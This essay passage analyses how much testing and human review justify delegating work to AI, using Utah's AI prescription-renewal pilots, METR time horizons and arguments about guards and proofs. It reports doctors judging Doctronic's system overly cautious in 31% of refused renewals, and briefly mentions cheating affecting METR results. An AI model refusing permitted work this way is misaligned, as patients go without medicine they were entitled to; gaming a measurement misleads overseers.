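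The reliability level is a weaker assurance than it may appear. If the top answer is right for all 50 questions in a sample, the reliability level is 98%, but the zero-failure equation still allows a failure probability of 5.8%. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 28% chance of scoring a reliability level above 95% on 50 questions. The guarantee holds on average over many possible samples, but a clinic has only one. The clinic can instead use the same 50 judgements to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability.

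The coverage guarantee is also an average over all questions, including those that the system hands to a person. If 95% coverage allows 50 misses in 1,000 questions, and the system acts alone on 600 of them, all 50 misses could be among the 600. The failure rate on those 600 would then be 8.3%, so the clinic would have to test the answers it delegates to the system separately.

Mouzouni assumes that every question has an acceptable answer, and coverage falls short where the model never produces one. Someone must also be able to tell when two answers mean the same thing. This is easy for a sum but hard for a letter, because ten drafts will all differ. The clinic could compare only the drug, dose and date in each draft, but the method would then not assess the rest of the letter.

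### Having people check the outputs

Human checking pays when

cost of a check + failure probability × share of failures missed × loss per failure < saving per task

If a check costs $3, only $2 of the billing service's $5 saving is left to cover the failures that the checker misses.

| | Highest acceptable failure probability | Clean cases needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.25% | 1,200 |
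| Checker catches 80% of failures | 0.5% | 600 |
| Checker catches 40% of failures | 0.17% | 1,800 |

A checker who catches fewer than 60% of failures makes the requirement stricter than no checking would. If a check costs $5 or more, the company should have its staff do the work themselves.

Experts can easily catch fewer than 60% of errors. Three radiologists read each of Sharma and colleagues' chest X-ray reports, and in 82% of the cases where any of them objected to a sentence, only one did. The average reader therefore flagged 39% to 45% of all the flagged sentences. If every objection was justified, a clinic with a single reader would have missed more than half of the errors. Some objections were not justified, so the share missed may be lower, though errors that all three overlooked would raise it.

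Those radiologists were in a study and looking for mistakes. A doctor who has just read 300 good letters may read the next one less carefully. The company can measure how many errors its checkers catch by planting known errors among the outputs. If a checker finds 70 of 100, the catch rate is about 70%, give or take nine percentage points. Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so the catch rate for real errors is probably somewhat lower.

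Reading an output on its own may not be enough to tell whether it is right. Pandey and colleagues compared confident right answers with confident wrong ones on 15 features that a user could see, such as length and hedging. A classifier that used all 15 had an AUROC of only 0.55, barely better than guessing. Checkers therefore have to go back to the patient's record or another source, which takes time. If a doctor needs six minutes to write a letter and five to check one, the model saves one minute. Checking a long report for omissions can take as long as writing it.

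### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is using several of these measures at once. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their medicine. The system looks up the latest prescription and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The conversation is open-ended, but the system can only renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and the list of drugs contains no controlled substances.

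Human checking of prescription renewals decreases in three phases under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

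Utah has since approved a riskier kind of pilot, in which software from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards. The table shows the most these reviews could establish, counting one case per patient.

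| | Cases reviewed so far | Upper bound if none has a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, end of first phase | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, end of second phase | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Nolla, end of first stage | 100 | 3.0% |
| Nolla, end of second stage | 500 | 0.6% |

A 3% bound may be good enough for a cream whose usual side effects are redness and peeling. A 1.2% bound is harder to accept for blood thinners, which are also on Doctronic's list. The 250 patients would also average little more than one case per drug. Utah has since tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can leave the first phase, and the office must approve the move. The 1.2% bound could then apply to each group, though not to each drug. Utah also removed butalbital and flecainide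 from the list.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase differently, with the company sampling only 10% of cases. Reviewing 100 of the next 1,000 patients instead of all of them would leave the bound at about 0.9%.

Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The doctors also judged the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

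The 97% figure is the more favorable one because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases, as in the senior review of the X-ray reports. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

The sample was small. With 250 cases, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals, including about five that neither doctor would have approved. The upper bound on the rate of such renewals would be nearly 6%, though such a renewal would not necessarily harm the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits either.

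Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. Overly cautious refusals made up about 9% of all requests (31% of the 28% refused), so approvals could rise from 72% to about 81%. But no adjustment would approve exactly the requests that doctors thought safe, and the new approvals would be borderline cases. The earlier reviews include no such approvals, so the company would need to restart its count of reviewed approvals.

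Sampling in the third phase will detect problems slowly. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 0.5% of them. A monthly sample of 5%, or 50 cases, has a 78% chance of containing no serious error. A year of samples would very probably reveal the problem, but by then about 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but not to move to the second. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

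In the acne pilot and others like it, the state requires the software to agree with doctors in at least 95% of cases and never miss a hard stop, which is a condition, such as pregnancy, that rules out treatment. If the software agreed with doctors in exactly 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10%. The requirement would be much stronger if it applied to this upper bound instead of the observed rate.

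### How required reliability shrinks the task

For longer work, people often have to decide how large a task to delegate. METR's time horizons are a rough guide for software. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and 80% of those that take about three hours.

METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length:

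ln(chance of success/chance of failure) = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

The two figures for Mythos Preview give a value of about 0.57 for *b*. Extending the curve to stricter requirements gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in a skilled person's time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | At least 16 hours | METR |
| 80% | About 3 hours | METR |
| 95% | About 27 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | Extrapolation |

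A manager who needs 99% success could therefore delegate only tasks so short that explaining them might take longer than doing them. The last two rows are illustrations, because they assume that the curve keeps its shape at lengths where the model rarely fails. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at three hours, the curve would be flatter and the 95% horizon would fall to about 13 minutes. METR's later measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the result varied so much depending on how cheating was treated.

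The horizons are also averages over METR's tasks, which may not resemble a company's own work. A manager can still use them to decide where to begin testing. Splitting a three-hour task into short pieces helps only if someone checks each piece before the next begins, because otherwise errors compound.

### Whether guards and proofs should replace tests

Bloomfield and Rushby describe critical-systems engineers who would not delegate dangerous work to a learned system on the basis of tests. These engineers hold that people who approve a critical system should understand nearly everything about how it works, what could go wrong and why it won't. Nobody understands a large network that well, so engineers should trust a simple guard that they do understand, and assume that the network can fail at any time.

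This argument is very strong for catastrophic failures. Testing would need billions of cases to show that the failure rate is below one in a billion, whereas engineers can analyse a simple guard completely. The argument is weaker for the clinic letter, because a guard can reject an impossible dose but nobody can write one that recognises a misleading summary. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that general-purpose systems can only be weakly guarded.

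Bloomfield and Rushby go further and describe language models as completely unpredictable because they have no explicit model of the world. That was too strong even for the GPT-5 models whose rates of misbehaviour OpenAI forecast to within a factor of two to five. Such forecasts are far too rough for deciding whether a model can control a reactor, but they are useful for deciding whether it can staff a help desk. Bloomfield and Rushby treat their view as one end of a range. They see value in combining it with the opposite view, that developers can gain some assurance by testing or restricting the learned system itself.

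*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for relying more on proofs. Its approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world that the system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will stay within the specification. If all three were sound, the guarantee would cover situations that no tester had thought of, including very rare ones.

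Critics doubt that anyone can write such a model for a human body or a busy hospital. The proof would apply to a real patient only as far as the model matched that patient, and people would have to check the match by observation, which brings back the problems of sampling and unseen cases. The model could allow for uncertainty about the patient, but allowing for a great deal might rule out every useful treatment. The approach looks most promising where the system acts on something that is already formal, such as code or the design of a chip.

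### Whether a growing record can justify growing autonomy

Waymo's record shows that letting a system operate autonomously can produce evidence no laboratory could. Cases in service come from the true operational profile, and they accumulate without anyone constructing them. A developer can start where failures do little harm, widen the task as the record grows, and stop if the failure rate rises. A regulator who insisted on complete proof beforehand would never see this evidence, and patients who now go without their medicine because they can't get an appointment would continue to go without it.

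By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, 1,250 renewals without a serious error give only about a 9% chance that the next 12,500 will also have none. A developer that delegates ten times as much in one step will therefore probably see at least one serious error, and it should know in advance how it will find such errors and what their consequences will be.

A record made under supervision is also weaker evidence for autonomy than it seems. Doctronic's first phase can show how often doctors disagree with the system, but not what happens when no doctor is checking. Patients may answer differently once they learn what gets a quick renewal, and pharmacists may stop asking questions. A record that depends on complaints will miss harm that nobody connects with the system. This case for autonomy is convincing when failures are visible, recoverable and frequent enough to count, as with minor car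 crashes but not a rare drug interaction.

### People are not tested exhaustively either

No hospital asks a new doctor to write 3,000 perfect letters before she works alone. Defenders of delegation point out that demanding this of a model sets a standard nobody else meets. The delegation rule as stated above does assume that a person never fails. If people and the system cause the same loss when they fail, the rule becomes

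upper bound < saving per task/loss per failure + human failure probability

If staff make a serious mistake in 0.5% of billing conversations, the system's bound has to be below 0.75%, not 0.25%, and about 400 clean conversations are enough to show that. The company therefore has to measure human performance too, with the same oracle. The Utah results show the need for this, because in most cases where the first doctor wanted more information, the second disagreed. A machine that matched either doctor perfectly would still have disagreed with the other.

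This argument lowers the required bound, but a test is still needed. A medical licence depends on years of supervised work as well as exams. We can also infer something about a doctor's performance on thousands of untested tasks from a few hundred exam questions, because people who can handle hard cases can usually handle easy ones, but this inference is less safe for a learned system.

Accountability gives a doctor a reason to be careful and to ask for help when she is unsure, because she can lose her licence. Utah tries to preserve this incentive by putting a licensed doctor's name on every renewal, requiring companies to insure themselves or hold reserves, and leaving patients free to sue. It is unclear how well this will work. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether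 the company behind the AI is responsible in the way that a signing doctor is. Even a clear answer would mainly help compensate patients and give companies a reason to test, and would not show how often the system fails.

One person's mistakes also reach fewer patients. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug sees perhaps 20 patients a day, and colleagues with different training may notice the error. If 1,000 clinics use the same model, they all have the same fault at the same time, and a second copy of the model would not catch it. A hospital could therefore reasonably let a model write routine letters if it fails no more often than the hospital's doctors, yet demand a much lower failure rate, or a safeguard built differently from the model, before letting one model renew prescriptions for a whole state.
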